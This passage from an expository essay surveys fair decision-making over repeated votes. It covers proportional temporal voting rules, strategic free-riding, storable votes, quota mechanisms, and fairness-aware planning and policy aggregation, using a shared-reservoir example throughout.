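The Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed the first of these rules in the 1890s. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among the people who approve of that decision. In every round, the rule chooses the option that keeps the highest total load on any person as low as possible. In the first round, rowing would put a load of ⅓ on each rower and fishing would put ½ on each angler, so rowing wins. A second day of rowing would raise each rower's load to ⅔, which is more than the ½ that fishing would put on each angler, so fishing wins next. The rule needs only information about past rounds and the current ballots.

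Phragmén's rule satisfies PJR, and the reservoir example shows why. Suppose the anglers had won only one of the five Saturdays. Their combined load would be 1, so another day of fishing would raise each angler's load to at most 1. The rule would therefore never have chosen rowing if that pushed a rower's load above 1. With loads of at most 1 each, the three rowers can carry at most 3 in total, so rowing can't have won the other four Saturdays.

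But Phragmén's rule fails even weak EJR. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters who face the same three options ten times. Three voters approve a and b, four approve a and c, two approve b and c, and one approves only b. The rule alternates between a and b. The six voters who approve c are entitled to six rounds, but each of them wins only five.

The method of equal shares also requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Each voter starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs the number of voters divided by the number of rounds, which is 1 here. The voters who approve an option pay for it, and the rule chooses the option for which the largest payment by any one voter is smallest. Rowing costs each rower ⅓ and fishing costs each angler ½, so rowing wins the first three Saturdays. The rowers then have no money left, and fishing wins the last two.

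This method satisfies weak EJR, but the order can hurt groups that agree only early on. If the fishing season closed after the third Saturday, the anglers would be entitled to one day (40% of three, rounded down) but would get none. Chandak and colleagues use a similar case to show that equal shares fails PJR and even JR.

Proportional approval voting needs every ballot for every round in advance. It gives each person 1 point for their first win, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and picks the plan with the most points. This is one way to make a rower's fifth Saturday count for less than an angler's first:

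| Days of rowing | Days of fishing | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.17 |

Chandak and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies EJR. The exact calculation is NP-hard, but a faster version also satisfies EJR. It starts with any plan and keeps changing single decisions as long as each change raises the score enough.

| Rule | What it must know | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
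|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phragmén's rule | Past and current ballots | Yes | No | No |
| Equal shares | Also the number of rounds | No | Yes | No |
| Proportional approval voting | All future ballots | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Edith Elkind and others have since proved that no rule can guarantee EJR without information about future ballots. It is an open problem whether a rule can guarantee weak EJR without either that information or the number of rounds.

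Not knowing future preferences can also make sharing less efficient. In another example from Chandak and colleagues, seven people vote seven times. Five always want b. The other two both want a in the first two rounds, and afterwards each wants something that nobody else does. Phragmén's rule and equal shares choose b five times and then give each of the two one round alone. Choosing a twice and then b five times would be better, because the majority would still win five rounds and each of the other two would win two instead of one. But both rules use only the votes so far, which don't show that the two will stop agreeing after the second round.

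### Tests on simulated and real votes

Chandak and colleagues first compared the rules on simulated voters. They placed the voters in clusters on a map, along with 20 or 40 options per round, and each voter approved the nearest options. Over 50 rounds, majority rule gave the highest average number of wins, as it must, but in two of the four arrangements the least satisfied quarter of voters almost never won. The proportional rules gave these voters many more wins, and proportional approval voting usually gave them the most.

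They then used anonymous ballot records from American elections in 2020 and 2022, in which people vote on many offices and yes-or-no questions at once. The data included 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California, with an average of 32 issues and 1,682 voters each, and 169 sets of ballots from Colorado. Proportional approval voting spread wins more evenly than the actual method, with almost the same average number of wins. This suggests that when people already agree on a lot, wins can be shared more evenly with little loss in the average. The test is weaker evidence of whether voters would like the outcome, because it counts a county clerk and a tax measure as equally important.

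The last test used the Moral Machine, a website where people say whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Chandak and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 197 countries to predict its people's answers, then had the models vote in 100 rounds. They also trained one combined model on equal numbers of answers from every country. The combined model chose the same option as majority rule in 84% of the rounds. The proportional rules distributed wins much more equally.

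The researchers chose dilemmas on which the countries disagreed, because the models tended to approve the same options when dilemmas were picked at random. The test therefore shows what happens when countries disagree strongly, but not how often they do. The votes were also predicted by models rather than cast by people, and each country had one vote regardless of its population.

### What proportionality costs

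At the reservoir, sharing the Saturdays lowers the total number of good days from 15 to 13. Teh calls the worst possible ratio between two such totals the price of proportional representation, and it can be much higher than 15/13. Suppose there are 100 voters and 100 rounds. Ten voters always want a, and each of the other 90 wants something different. Choosing a every time gives 1,000 wins. But every voter is entitled to one round, so even JR requires 90 rounds for the other 90 voters. The total falls to 10 × 10 + 90 = 190, less than a fifth as much. With n voters and n rounds, the worst ratio is at least √n/2.

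With more rounds, JR sacrifices a smaller share of the total wins. If the same 100 people vote 1,000 times, JR still requires only 90 rounds for the loners, so the total is 9,190 wins instead of 10,000. Teh proves that the price of JR approaches 1, which means no loss, as the number of rounds becomes large compared with the number of voters. The loss under PJR and EJR doesn't shrink in this way, because the loners' entitlements grow with the number of rounds. Each loner is now due ten rounds, so the total is 1,900, again less than a fifth of the maximum.

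These numbers are a weaker argument against proportionality than they seem. The plan with 10,000 wins gives nothing to 90 people out of 100. Its total is high only because ten people happen to like the same thing, and because adding up wins gives each person's thousandth win the same weight as someone else's first. The figures do show that people with nothing in common will get little from their collective decisions, however they share them.

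### Rankings instead of approvals

All these guarantees assume that people say which options they find acceptable. If they only rank the options, the council can't tell which ones are acceptable, because a second choice may be almost as good as the first or barely tolerable. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, count each voter's top choices as approved and require a single series of decisions to be proportional wherever the cutoff for approval falls.

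This is impossible in many cases. No version of EJR can always be satisfied, even with only three options. If the line is at the same rank for every voter and round, some series of decisions always satisfies PJR, but finding it requires knowing all the rankings in advance. If the line may move between rounds, even JR can be impossible for groups that agree only some of the time, although PJR remains possible for groups that always agree. If each voter may have a different line in each round, PJR is not guaranteed even for those groups. In that case, letting voters take turns choosing comes as close to PJR as any rule can.

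Approvals avoid this problem, but like grades they work only if people mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable".

### Checking whether a plan is fair

A group that feels ignored may want to check whether the council has kept its promise. This is hard because the axioms apply to every possible group, and 50 voters can form about a quadrillion groups. Checking JR, PJR or EJR is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

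*Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) proposes an axiom that implies EJR but is easier to check, and that gives groups credit for partial agreement. For a given number β, the test considers everyone who has won fewer than β rounds. For each round, it finds the largest number of these people who approve the same option, then adds up these numbers across rounds. The plan fails if the total is more than β times the number of voters, and a total exactly equal to that needs a further check. Repeating this for each value of β is enough to test the plan.

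Suppose the council has chosen rowing five times. With β = 1, the two anglers are the people below the line. Both approve fishing on all five Saturdays, so the sum is 10, which exceeds the limit of 5, and the plan fails. The test also identifies the anglers as the group with the complaint. Teh shows how to compute, in reasonable time, a plan that passes, but the method needs all the ballots in advance.

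### One formula for every decision

Some decision-makers can't hold a vote on every decision. A housing office, for example, may have to rank thousands of applicants with one scoring formula that everybody can read in advance. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask whether a single fixed formula can be proportional.

The usual method averages the weights people want to put on each feature of an applicant. Suppose 60% of people want one set of weights and 40% want exactly the opposite. The average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the majority's weights, which ranks applicants just as the majority would, so the minority disagrees with the order of every pair.

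Baharav and colleagues propose an angular mean instead. The method treats each set of weights as an arrow and picks the arrow that minimises the sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows, so larger groups count for more. In this example, that arrow lies 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. If applicants are spread evenly in all directions, the majority agrees with the ranking on 1 − 72/180 = 60% of pairs and the minority on 1 − 108/180 = 40%.

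The researchers prove that, with such evenly spread applicants, the angular mean gives every group at least its share in the long run. No fixed formula can guarantee this within each batch of applicants, but the gap closes quickly as batches get larger. In three real datasets, people's views were so similar that every method tested was proportional. When the researchers selected for more disagreement, the angular mean did much better than the ordinary mean, and a rule that could adjust its ranking to each batch did better still.

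In the 60-40 example, the arrow is 72° from one group and 108° from the other. It points mostly in a third direction, so the formula ranks applicants largely by features that neither group cares about. The minority gets its 40%, but partly by chance. If the two groups took turns instead, each would at least get some rankings it had reasons for.

### Unequal issues

The rules so far count wins, which works for Saturdays because they are much alike. Suppose instead that one of the five votes decides whether to build a marina and the other four decide what colour to paint four sheds. A proportional rule gives the anglers two of the five decisions, but both can be about sheds. A council that wants the marina can also schedule that vote first. Perpetual Consensus, Phragmén's rule and equal shares all give the first vote to the larger group, because nobody has won anything yet.

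Chandak and colleagues mention weighting issues by importance as a possible extension. In Phragmén's rule, for example, the marina could create a load of 3 instead of 1. The rowers would still get it, but the anglers would choose the colour of three sheds instead of two. This works if everyone agrees that a marina is worth three sheds, but if the rowers think it is worth three and the anglers think it is worth twenty, somebody has to choose between the two figures. Asking people how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate, unless they have to give up something in return.

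A harder objection is that winning later votes can't make up for some losses. If the marina destroys the only place where the fish spawn, the anglers will have nothing left to fish for. The same is true of a vote that forces a family out of its home or forbids a minority to worship. The axioms count each of these as one lost round, so a council could take away a minority's right to worship, let it decide the next four questions, and still pass every test in this section.

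The usual answer is to keep such matters out of the sharing, by making them rights that no vote can remove or by giving the people most affected a veto. This gives stronger protection than a proportional rule can, but somebody must decide which matters qualify, and a majority that loses important votes will want to keep the list short. A veto also favours whatever already exists. If the anglers can block the marina and the rowers can block its removal, the result depends on whether the marina has already been built.

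Proportional rules also depend on the same people staying to the end. Under equal shares, the anglers wait until the fourth Saturday for their first turn, so an angler who moves away after the third has lost every vote. For people who may leave, a limit on how many votes in a row they can lose can matter more than an exact share of the total.

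## Strategic voting and the strength of preferences

Proportional rules depend on ballots, and people don't always fill those in honestly. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins.

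With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option win. Drawing one ballot at random is strategyproof with any number of options. Gibbard showed that, whatever form the ballot takes, if a procedure has three or more possible results, no dictator and no element of chance, people sometimes have to guess how others will vote before they can choose their own best ballot. For example, suppose someone likes rowing best, then fishing, then swimming, and the council asks people which activities they approve of. She should approve fishing if its main rival is swimming, but not if its main rival is rowing.

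This problem disappears if people care only about whether the result is acceptable to them, which is the assumption behind the proportional rules for repeated votes. In a single vote, they can then safely approve everything they find acceptable. But when votes are repeated, people have a new reason to lie, because proportional rules give more influence to those who have won less.

### Voting against what you want

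Suppose a rower, an angler and a swimmer share the reservoir for two Saturdays. On the first, all three want to repair the jetty. On the second, each wants only their own sport. The council uses Phragmén's rule, which divides a load of 1 among the supporters of each decision and keeps the highest total load on any one person as low as possible.

| First Saturday's ballots | Loads after the repair (rower, angler, swimmer) | Load if their own sport wins next | Second Saturday |
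|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1⅓, 1⅓, 1⅓ | Tie, say rowing |
| Swimmer votes for swimming instead | ½, ½, 0 | 1½, 1½, 1 | Swimming |

The repair goes ahead either way, but by pretending not to want it, the swimmer gets both Saturdays instead of one. Borodin and Lueger (2026) use a similar example in *Online Temporal Voting* to show that Phragmén's rule is not strategyproof. They show the same for the method of equal shares, with a case where a voter lies in two of four rounds and wins all four instead of three.

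The trick works only if enough other people vote honestly. If the angler also votes for his own sport on the first Saturday, the repair, fishing and swimming tie with one vote each, and the council may not repair a jetty that everybody wants repaired.

Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this kind of lie free-riding. They study two large families of rules. Rules in the first give each voter points for each win, with later wins counting no more than earlier ones, as in proportional approval voting. Rules in the second sort voters from least to most satisfied and weight them by position, as maximin does. Free-riding can benefit a voter under every rule in both families except the one that adds up everybody's wins. That rule prevents free-riding because it decides every issue separately, but it also gives the rowers all 52 Saturdays.

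### How often the lie pays

Free-riding can also backfire. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five voters and five issues. The rule decides one issue at a time, each time making the lowest number of wins as high as possible, and it chooses option a if there is a tie. These are the results for voter 1:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 | Voter 1's real wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
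| Voter 1 wants | b | a | b | b | b | |
| Winner if voter 1 is honest | a | a | a | b | b | 3 |
| Winner if voter 1 claims to want b on issue 2 | a | a | b | a | a | 2 |

After voter 1 lies, they seem to have won nothing, so the rule gives them the third issue. But then three voters appear equally badly off, and no option on the fourth or fifth issue would help all three. The tie-break selects option a on both issues, so voter 1 loses two issues they would have won by voting honestly.

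To see how common this is, the researchers simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters, 20 issues and four options per issue. Voters and options were random points on a square, and each voter approved the nearest option and any others almost as near. For every voter and issue, the researchers checked what would happen if the voter opposed a winning option they liked.

Many lies changed nothing for the liar. Of those that did, an average of 3.7% harmed the liar when the rule gave each voter a weight of 1/(1 + past wins), compared with 17.2% under a rule that always puts the worst-off voters first. Lackner and colleagues call this risk considerable and conclude that free-riding is less tempting than it looks. That is plausible for the second rule, but 3.7% is a weak deterrent under the first, because about 96% of the lies that make any difference help the liar.

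They also prove that, for many rules, it is computationally hard to decide whether free-riding would benefit a voter, even if that voter knows every ballot on every issue. This offers limited protection, since people can free-ride on a hunch. A large electorate probably helps more, because one ballot seldom changes the result. In a small club, other members may notice when someone who has always complained about the jetty votes against repairing it.

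### Can a proportional rule be strategyproof?

Borodin and Lueger ask what is possible when a rule must decide each round without information about later ones. They first consider a weaker requirement, that no voter can get a better result in the current round by lying in it. Phragmén's rule and equal shares meet this requirement, and so do rules that add up voters' weights and adjust them after each decision.

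This is enough if voters care almost entirely about the present. But the swimmer loses nothing on the first Saturday by lying, and she gains influence on the second. Anyone who expects to disagree with the others later has a reason to lie, even without knowing what the next vote will be about.

A rota, in which people take turns to choose alone, is fully strategyproof. The person whose turn it is gets an acceptable result by voting honestly, and nobody else's ballot counts. Over a short period, a rota may not be proportional. If the five users of the reservoir take turns and the two anglers go first, the three rowers get neither of the first two Saturdays, although they are entitled to one. The shortfall matters less over a longer period, because with five people no group is ever more than one round short of what proportional justified representation (PJR) requires, whether they vote 10 times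 or 1,000.

A rota still has the drawback of ignoring four ballots out of five. Borodin and Lueger know of no rule that is both strategyproof and exactly proportional. Dominik Peters has proved that, in elections that fill several seats at once, even a very weak form of proportionality conflicts with strategyproofness. It seems reasonable to expect the same for repeated votes, but nobody has proved it.

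Some guarantees hold despite a certain amount of lying. Justified representation (JR) guarantees a group only one win. If one person outside the group lies, the group's own ballots still entitle it to that win. If a member lies and gains by it, that member has won at least one round, so the group has too. Proportional justified representation (PJR) is less robust to lying. Three rowers out of five are entitled to 30 of 50 Saturdays, but if one of them pretends to want something else every week, PJR guarantees the other two only 20.

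### Storable votes

Under a rota, an angler's turn may fall on the first day of the season or on a wet Saturday in November, and she can't exchange one for the other. Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes to let people use more of their influence on the decisions they care about most. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested a version in which everybody has one regular vote for each decision and a stock of bonus votes to add whenever they like. The side with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

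Suppose the rower and the angler are the only voters, and each has two bonus votes to use across two decisions. Each decision is worth between 0 and 100 to each voter, and they learn what the second is worth to them only after the first is over. In equilibrium, where neither can expect to gain by changing strategy alone, each voter uses both bonus votes on the first decision if it is worth more than 50 to them, and otherwise saves both for the second.

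| Decision | Rower | Angler | Votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dredge the boat channel | For, worth 80 | Against, worth 30 | 3 to 1 | Dredge |
| Close the spawning bay in May | Against, worth 20 | For, worth 60 | 1 to 3 | Close |

Each wins the decision they care about more, for a total of 140. With one vote each, both decisions would be ties, and tossing coins would give an average total of 95. But the rower takes a risk by using her bonus votes early. If closing the bay turned out to be worth 90 to her and only 10 to the angler, she would still lose that vote, and the total would be 90 instead of the average of 105 from tossing coins.

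Storable votes also remove the swimmer's reason to oppose the jetty repair. Voters get no credit for losing, so she can cast her regular vote for the repair and save her bonus votes for the next Saturday.

To find out whether people can use the system, the researchers ran an experiment with 182 students at Caltech and UCLA in its main sessions. Groups of two, three or six voted on a series of two or three proposals, one after another, and each student had as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer gave each student a random value from −100 to 100 for each proposal, and students earned money for the proposals that went their way. They then joined new groups for another series, usually completing 30 in all.

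Casella and colleagues measured efficiency on a scale from 0% to 100%. A group scores 0% if it decides at random whenever its members disagree, and 100% if it always sides with the higher total value. These are the theoretical predictions:

| Group size | Proposals | One vote per proposal | Storable votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 37% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 85.7% | 80.4% to 85.7%, depending on the equilibrium |
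| 3 | 3 | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| 6 | 2 | 80.8% | 86.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 80.8% | 86.1% |

The students' results were very close to the theory's predictions in all six conditions, even though the students switched from saving votes to using them at different points than the theory predicts. Nearly all of them cast more votes when they cared more. People seem to get most of the benefit from this obvious rule of thumb, which is encouraging for practical use.

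In the paper's calculations for groups of two to seven people, storable votes do better than ordinary voting in every even-sized group and in no odd-sized group. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from breaking ties. Casella and colleagues expect the gains to become more reliable in larger groups or over more decisions, and they show that members who coordinate their strategies can always gain on average.

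The students' values were also random and unrelated, so no group had a permanent minority. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, argue that the system could give minorities more power without making decisions less efficient overall. Suppose the three rowers and two anglers disagree on three decisions and have three bonus votes each. If the anglers put all their bonus votes on one decision, they cast eight votes on it. If the rowers spread theirs evenly, they cast six on each decision, so the anglers win one decision instead of none. But if the rowers guess which decision the anglers have chosen, they can win that one too.

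Casella and colleagues know of no institution that has used pure storable votes. The most similar system is cumulative voting, in which each person divides several votes among the candidates in one election. Illinois elected its lower house this way until 1980, and many companies still elect their boards this way.

### Limiting how often people can say "this matters"

The idea of storable votes led Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, to study how much a group can gain by linking many decisions. In their voting example, two people face a series of yes-or-no decisions. On each decision, each person favors yes or no and has a stake of 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. When the two disagree, the goal is to side with whoever has more at stake, or to toss a coin if the stakes are equal.

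With only one decision, everyone will claim it's worth 2. The linking mechanism prevents this with quotas. Over 100 decisions, each person must report "for, worth 2" exactly 25 times, "against, worth 2" 25 times, and so on. The council then treats the reports as true.

Suppose the rower has one decision worth 2 and another worth 1, and can't predict the angler's reports. Half the time the angler will agree with her, and otherwise he is equally likely to report 1 or 2 against her. She therefore wins with probability ⅞ if she reports 2 and ⅝ if she reports 1:

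| Her reports on the two decisions | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (honest) | 2 × ⅞ + 1 × ⅝ = 2.375 |
| 1 and 2 (swapped) | 2 × ⅝ + 1 × ⅞ = 2.125 |
| 2 and 2 (exaggerated) | 2 × ⅞ + 1 × ⅞ = 2.625 |

A voter would gain most by exaggerating the strength of her preferences, but the quota means that for every extra 2 she reports on one decision, she must report one fewer on another. Swapping the reports therefore only moves her influence from the decision she cares about more to the one she cares about less.

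The quota itself forces some misreporting, because most people's stakes won't be high on exactly half the decisions. If we look only at stakes, not at whether people are for or against, the average share of forced misreports is 19% with 4 decisions, 4% with 100 and 0.4% with 10,000.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version for any number of people. The council can aim for any decision rule that is Pareto-efficient on average, before people learn their stakes. As the number of linked decisions grows, anyone who is as truthful as the quota allows can expect close to what they would get if everyone were honest, whatever the others do. Even groups that coordinate their lies gain almost nothing. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that the published paper had set too tight a limit on the number of lies, in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints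 by Linking Decisions”*. The theorem holds with a looser limit, under which the share of lies still shrinks to zero.

### What a quota needs to work

The council has to know how often each person's stakes are high. Suppose it assumes that everyone's stakes are high half the time, but the true figures are 20% for the rower and 80% for the angler. The rower must then exaggerate their stakes on 30% of the decisions, and the angler must understate theirs on 30%. Linking more decisions does not reduce these shares. If the council instead sets quotas from past reports, people have a reason to exaggerate early on to get a larger quota later.

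The proof also assumes that the decisions are independent, so that people can't tell where their influence will count most. Suppose the rower knows that the angler agrees with her on the decision worth 2 and will report 1 against her on the decision worth 1. If she reports honestly, she wins the first and has an even chance on the second, for an expected value of 2.5. If she swaps her reports, she wins both and gets 3. This is a mild form of free-riding, since she understates her support for something that will pass anyway.

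The outcome of one decision also must not affect the value of another. A new slipway may be worth little to the rower unless the council also dredges the channel, and the rower can't express that by reporting on the two separately.

The mechanism is also hard to apply over time, because people report on all the linked decisions at once, whereas a council that votes every Saturday needs nearly two years to reach 100. If people instead report as each decision comes up, the quota will determine their last few answers. If an angler takes up rowing in the second year, his quota may also no longer fit what he cares about. So linking more decisions reduces forced misreporting but gives preferences more time to drift. A better design may need fewer decisions. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined mechanism for a buyer and a seller who bargain over many identical items at once. Its losses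 shrink exponentially with the number of items, much faster than in the original.

Even when all these assumptions hold, a quota shows only which decisions matter most to each person, not who has more at stake overall. In the voting example, everyone can report a stake of 2 on half the decisions. A family that depends on the reservoir for its living can therefore report a 2 no more often than someone who rows there twice a year. To give the family more influence, the council must still make an interpersonal comparison.

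## Planning when today's choice changes tomorrow's options

Proportional rules, storable votes and quotas are all designed for a series of decisions that is fixed in advance. At the reservoir, this spring's decision affects next spring's water level, so the council has to choose a policy that covers every situation that may follow. The council may also have to keep track of its past decisions, because what is fair to people often depends on what they have already received.

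The economist Mark Machina gave this example in 1989. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin objects that a minute ago his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. Machina expects any mother to answer that Benjamin has had his chance.

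The toss has changed nothing visible. The treat is still in the mother's hand and neither child has eaten it. If her policy depended only on these facts, she would have to keep tossing forever or never toss at all. To toss exactly once, as Diamond's argument for lotteries requires, she must remember whether she has already tossed.

### When to check whether a plan is fair

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. The more economical plan sends 20,000 doses a month, to A for the first two months and to B for the last two. The other sends each country 10,000 doses a month. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the economical one B gets nothing for the first two months, and early doses may prevent more illness than later ones.

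Whether the plans count as equally fair depends on when somebody checks:

- Long-term fairness looks only at the totals at the end.
- Periodic fairness looks at the totals so far at regular intervals and combines the results.
- Anytime fairness does the same after every step.

Alamdari and colleagues let the user choose the formula. Suppose that at each check the score is the number of doses, in thousands, that the worse-supplied country has received so far, and that the scores are then added up:

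| Who gets each month's shipment | Check at the end | Every two months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 40 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60 |
| A, B, A, B | 40 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 0 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 80 |
| A, B, B, A | 40 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 0 + 20 + 20 + 40 = 80 |
| Half to each | 40 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 |

If sending a whole shipment to one country is cheaper, checking every two months may be a reasonable compromise, because it penalises serving A first but lets the countries alternate. The checks can also depend on events, such as the delivery of each million doses. COVAX, the international programme that distributed Covid vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation method accounted for past deliveries.

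Adding up one score per month doesn't show who was behind. Under "A, B, A, B", country A is ahead in months one and three and never behind. Under "A, B, B, A", each country is ahead for one month, but the score is the same. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also measure how far each stakeholder is above or below the average at each check, and add up these differences over time. Country A's total is +20 under "A, B, A, B" and 0 under "A, B, B, A". But this treats being ahead in month three as full compensation for being behind in month one, even though being ahead later doesn't help somebody who fell ill while waiting.

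*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* applies the same approach to conflicting tastes. In its example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their favourite type of restaurant so far. The plan's score is the product of the counts from all these checks, which discourages the assistant from making one friend wait until the end. But if anyone's count is 0 after the first ten dinners, the score stays at 0, so the assistant has no reason to make it up to them later. Adding 1 to every count before multiplying would solve this.

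### Putting the history into the state

A decision-maker that had to consider every possible history would soon have too many to handle. Three children can receive 24 doughnuts in about 282 billion different orders. But if fairness depends only on how many doughnuts each child has had, the decision-maker needs to consider only 2,925 combinations of counts.

Once the decision-maker adds these counts to the state, as it did with the extra numbers for patience, it has an ordinary Markov decision process again, with the fairness score at each step as the reward. If fairness checks come every few months, the state must also include a counter for the time until the next one. If the council cares only about the worst moment, the state must include the worst fairness score so far.

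Alamdari and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough to track how well each stakeholder has done only under two conditions. The measure must have a finite number of possible values, and a simple machine with fixed memory must be able to update it as events happen. A record of whose turn it is meets both conditions. A running total fails the first if the series is endless, because the total can grow without limit, but it causes no difficulty if the series has a known end.

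Even with the right memory, a machine that learns by trial and error has to try its actions under many combinations of counts. Alamdari and colleagues speed this up with a method called FairQCM. They tested it on a simulated shop that bakes 100 doughnuts, one at a time, for five customers. Each customer is at the counter 80% of the time, and giving a doughnut to someone who isn't there wastes it. The reward rises with the product of everyone's counts after 1 is added to each.

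Who comes to the counter doesn't depend on who has already eaten, so after every real step the machine can calculate what would have happened if the customers had already had one or two more doughnuts each. FairQCM learns from up to 32 of these hypothetical steps for each real one. Over ten runs of 1,000 rounds, it scored higher than a machine that stored the same counts but learned only from real steps, and higher than one that used a neural network to keep track of the past.

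The second test simulated a bank and four loan applicants in two groups. At the start, applicants in one group had a 50% chance of repaying and those in the other had a 90% chance. The score fell as the gap between the groups' numbers of loans grew. FairQCM again did best, and every method reached the bank's profit target of 10%. However, the score counts every loan as a benefit, even though a default lowers the borrower's credit score. Members of the first group default on half their early loans, so an equal number of loans may benefit them much less than the second group.

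### Average results and actual results

When a policy's results depend on chance, the council can apply a welfare function in two ways. It can average each stakeholder's possible results and apply the function to those averages, which gives the welfare of expected results. Or it can apply the function to each possible outcome and average the answers, which gives the expected welfare of actual results.

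The two measures agree if the formula is a sum, but not if it is a product, as in the Nash rule. In the earlier choice between policies worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a coin toss between the first two scores 25 by the first measure (5 × 5) and 0 by the second (the average of 10 × 0 and 0 × 10). The compromise, (4, 4), scores 16 by both.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends looking at actual results when a single run of the policy matters most, and at expected results when the policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate. To see why, suppose the council makes this choice every year and adds up each stakeholder's results without discounting:

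| Years | Product of expected totals, tossing every year | Average product of actual totals, tossing every year | Compromise every year | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 64 | 100 |
| 3 | 225 | 150 | 144 | 200 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 2,250 | 1,600 | 2,500 |

Good and bad luck tend to even out, so from the third year on, yearly tosses beat the compromise by either measure. Taking turns does even better on actual results because it doesn't rely on luck.

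The council could also toss a coin once and give the winner all ten years. Each stakeholder would expect 50, so the welfare of expected results would be 2,500, the same as for taking turns. But one stakeholder would actually get 100 and the other nothing, so the product of their actual results would be 0. A council that looks only at expected results therefore has no reason to prefer taking turns to a single draw. This is a serious drawback if the same people live with the result throughout.

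Judging fairness by actual results also has drawbacks. The best action now depends on what each stakeholder has received so far, so the council must keep a record of this, and it may again reject a toss that both stakeholders want. *Remembering to Be Fair* takes this approach, scoring the fairness of each possible history and then averaging the scores.

### Policies as points

Voting on whole policies requires only rankings, whereas a welfare function requires utilities that can be compared between people, but there may be far too many policies to list. With 243 states and 6 actions, the number of policies that never randomise has 190 digits, and allowing randomisation makes the number infinite. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari and colleagues avoid listing them by treating every policy as a point in space.

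Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Suppose the only decision at the reservoir is whether to have rowing or fishing on Saturdays, and the water level never changes. A policy of rowing on 60% of Saturdays is the point (0.6, 0.4). The policies form a line segment from (1, 0), always rowing, to (0, 1), always fishing.

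In the full reservoir problem, there are two actions in each of two states, so each point has four coordinates. With a discount factor of 0.9, this year makes up 10% of the total weight, next year 9%, the year after 8.1%, and so on. Starting with a full reservoir, the three simple policies have these shares:

| Policy | Full, release | Full, store | Low, release | Low, store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
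| Store every year | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Release when full, store when low | 69% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Release every year | 18% | 0% | 82% | 0% |

No policy can release from a full reservoir all the time, because the water runs down. Given this constraint, the possible points form a flat triangle with the three simple policies at its corners. In larger problems, they form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions.

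The council can turn any point back into a policy. Halfway between "store every year" and "release when full, store when low", the shares are 34.5% for releasing when full, 50% for storing when full and 15.5% for storing when low. The reservoir is therefore full 84.5% of the time (34.5% + 50%). To produce these shares, the council would release with a probability of 41% (34.5 / 84.5) whenever the reservoir is full, and always store when it is low.

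A stakeholder's average yearly reward is the sum of each of these shares times its reward in the original table. Policies that are equally good for the farmers therefore lie on a straight line across the triangle, with all the policies they like less on one side. The fraction of the triangle's area on that side replaces a policy's place in a ranking. Farmers prefer the halfway policy to 47% of all policies, and fishers prefer it to 79%. In more dimensions, volume replaces area. Doubling a stakeholder's rewards doesn't move the lines, so it doesn't change these percentages.

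### Four ways to vote on policies

*Policy Aggregation* adapts several voting rules to this setting. In the reservoir example, with farmers and fishers as one stakeholder each, the best compromises always store water in low years and differ in how often they release it in full ones:

| Chance of release when full | Farmers prefer it to | Fishers prefer it to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% of policies | 100% of policies |
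| 52% | 68% | 68% |
| 63% | 82% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 14% |

The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total of these percentages, which here is the policy with a 63% chance of release. It doesn't guarantee any stakeholder a minimum percentage. No known fast method always finds the winner, and Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. They give a fast approximation for cases where the winner is fairly high on everyone's scale.

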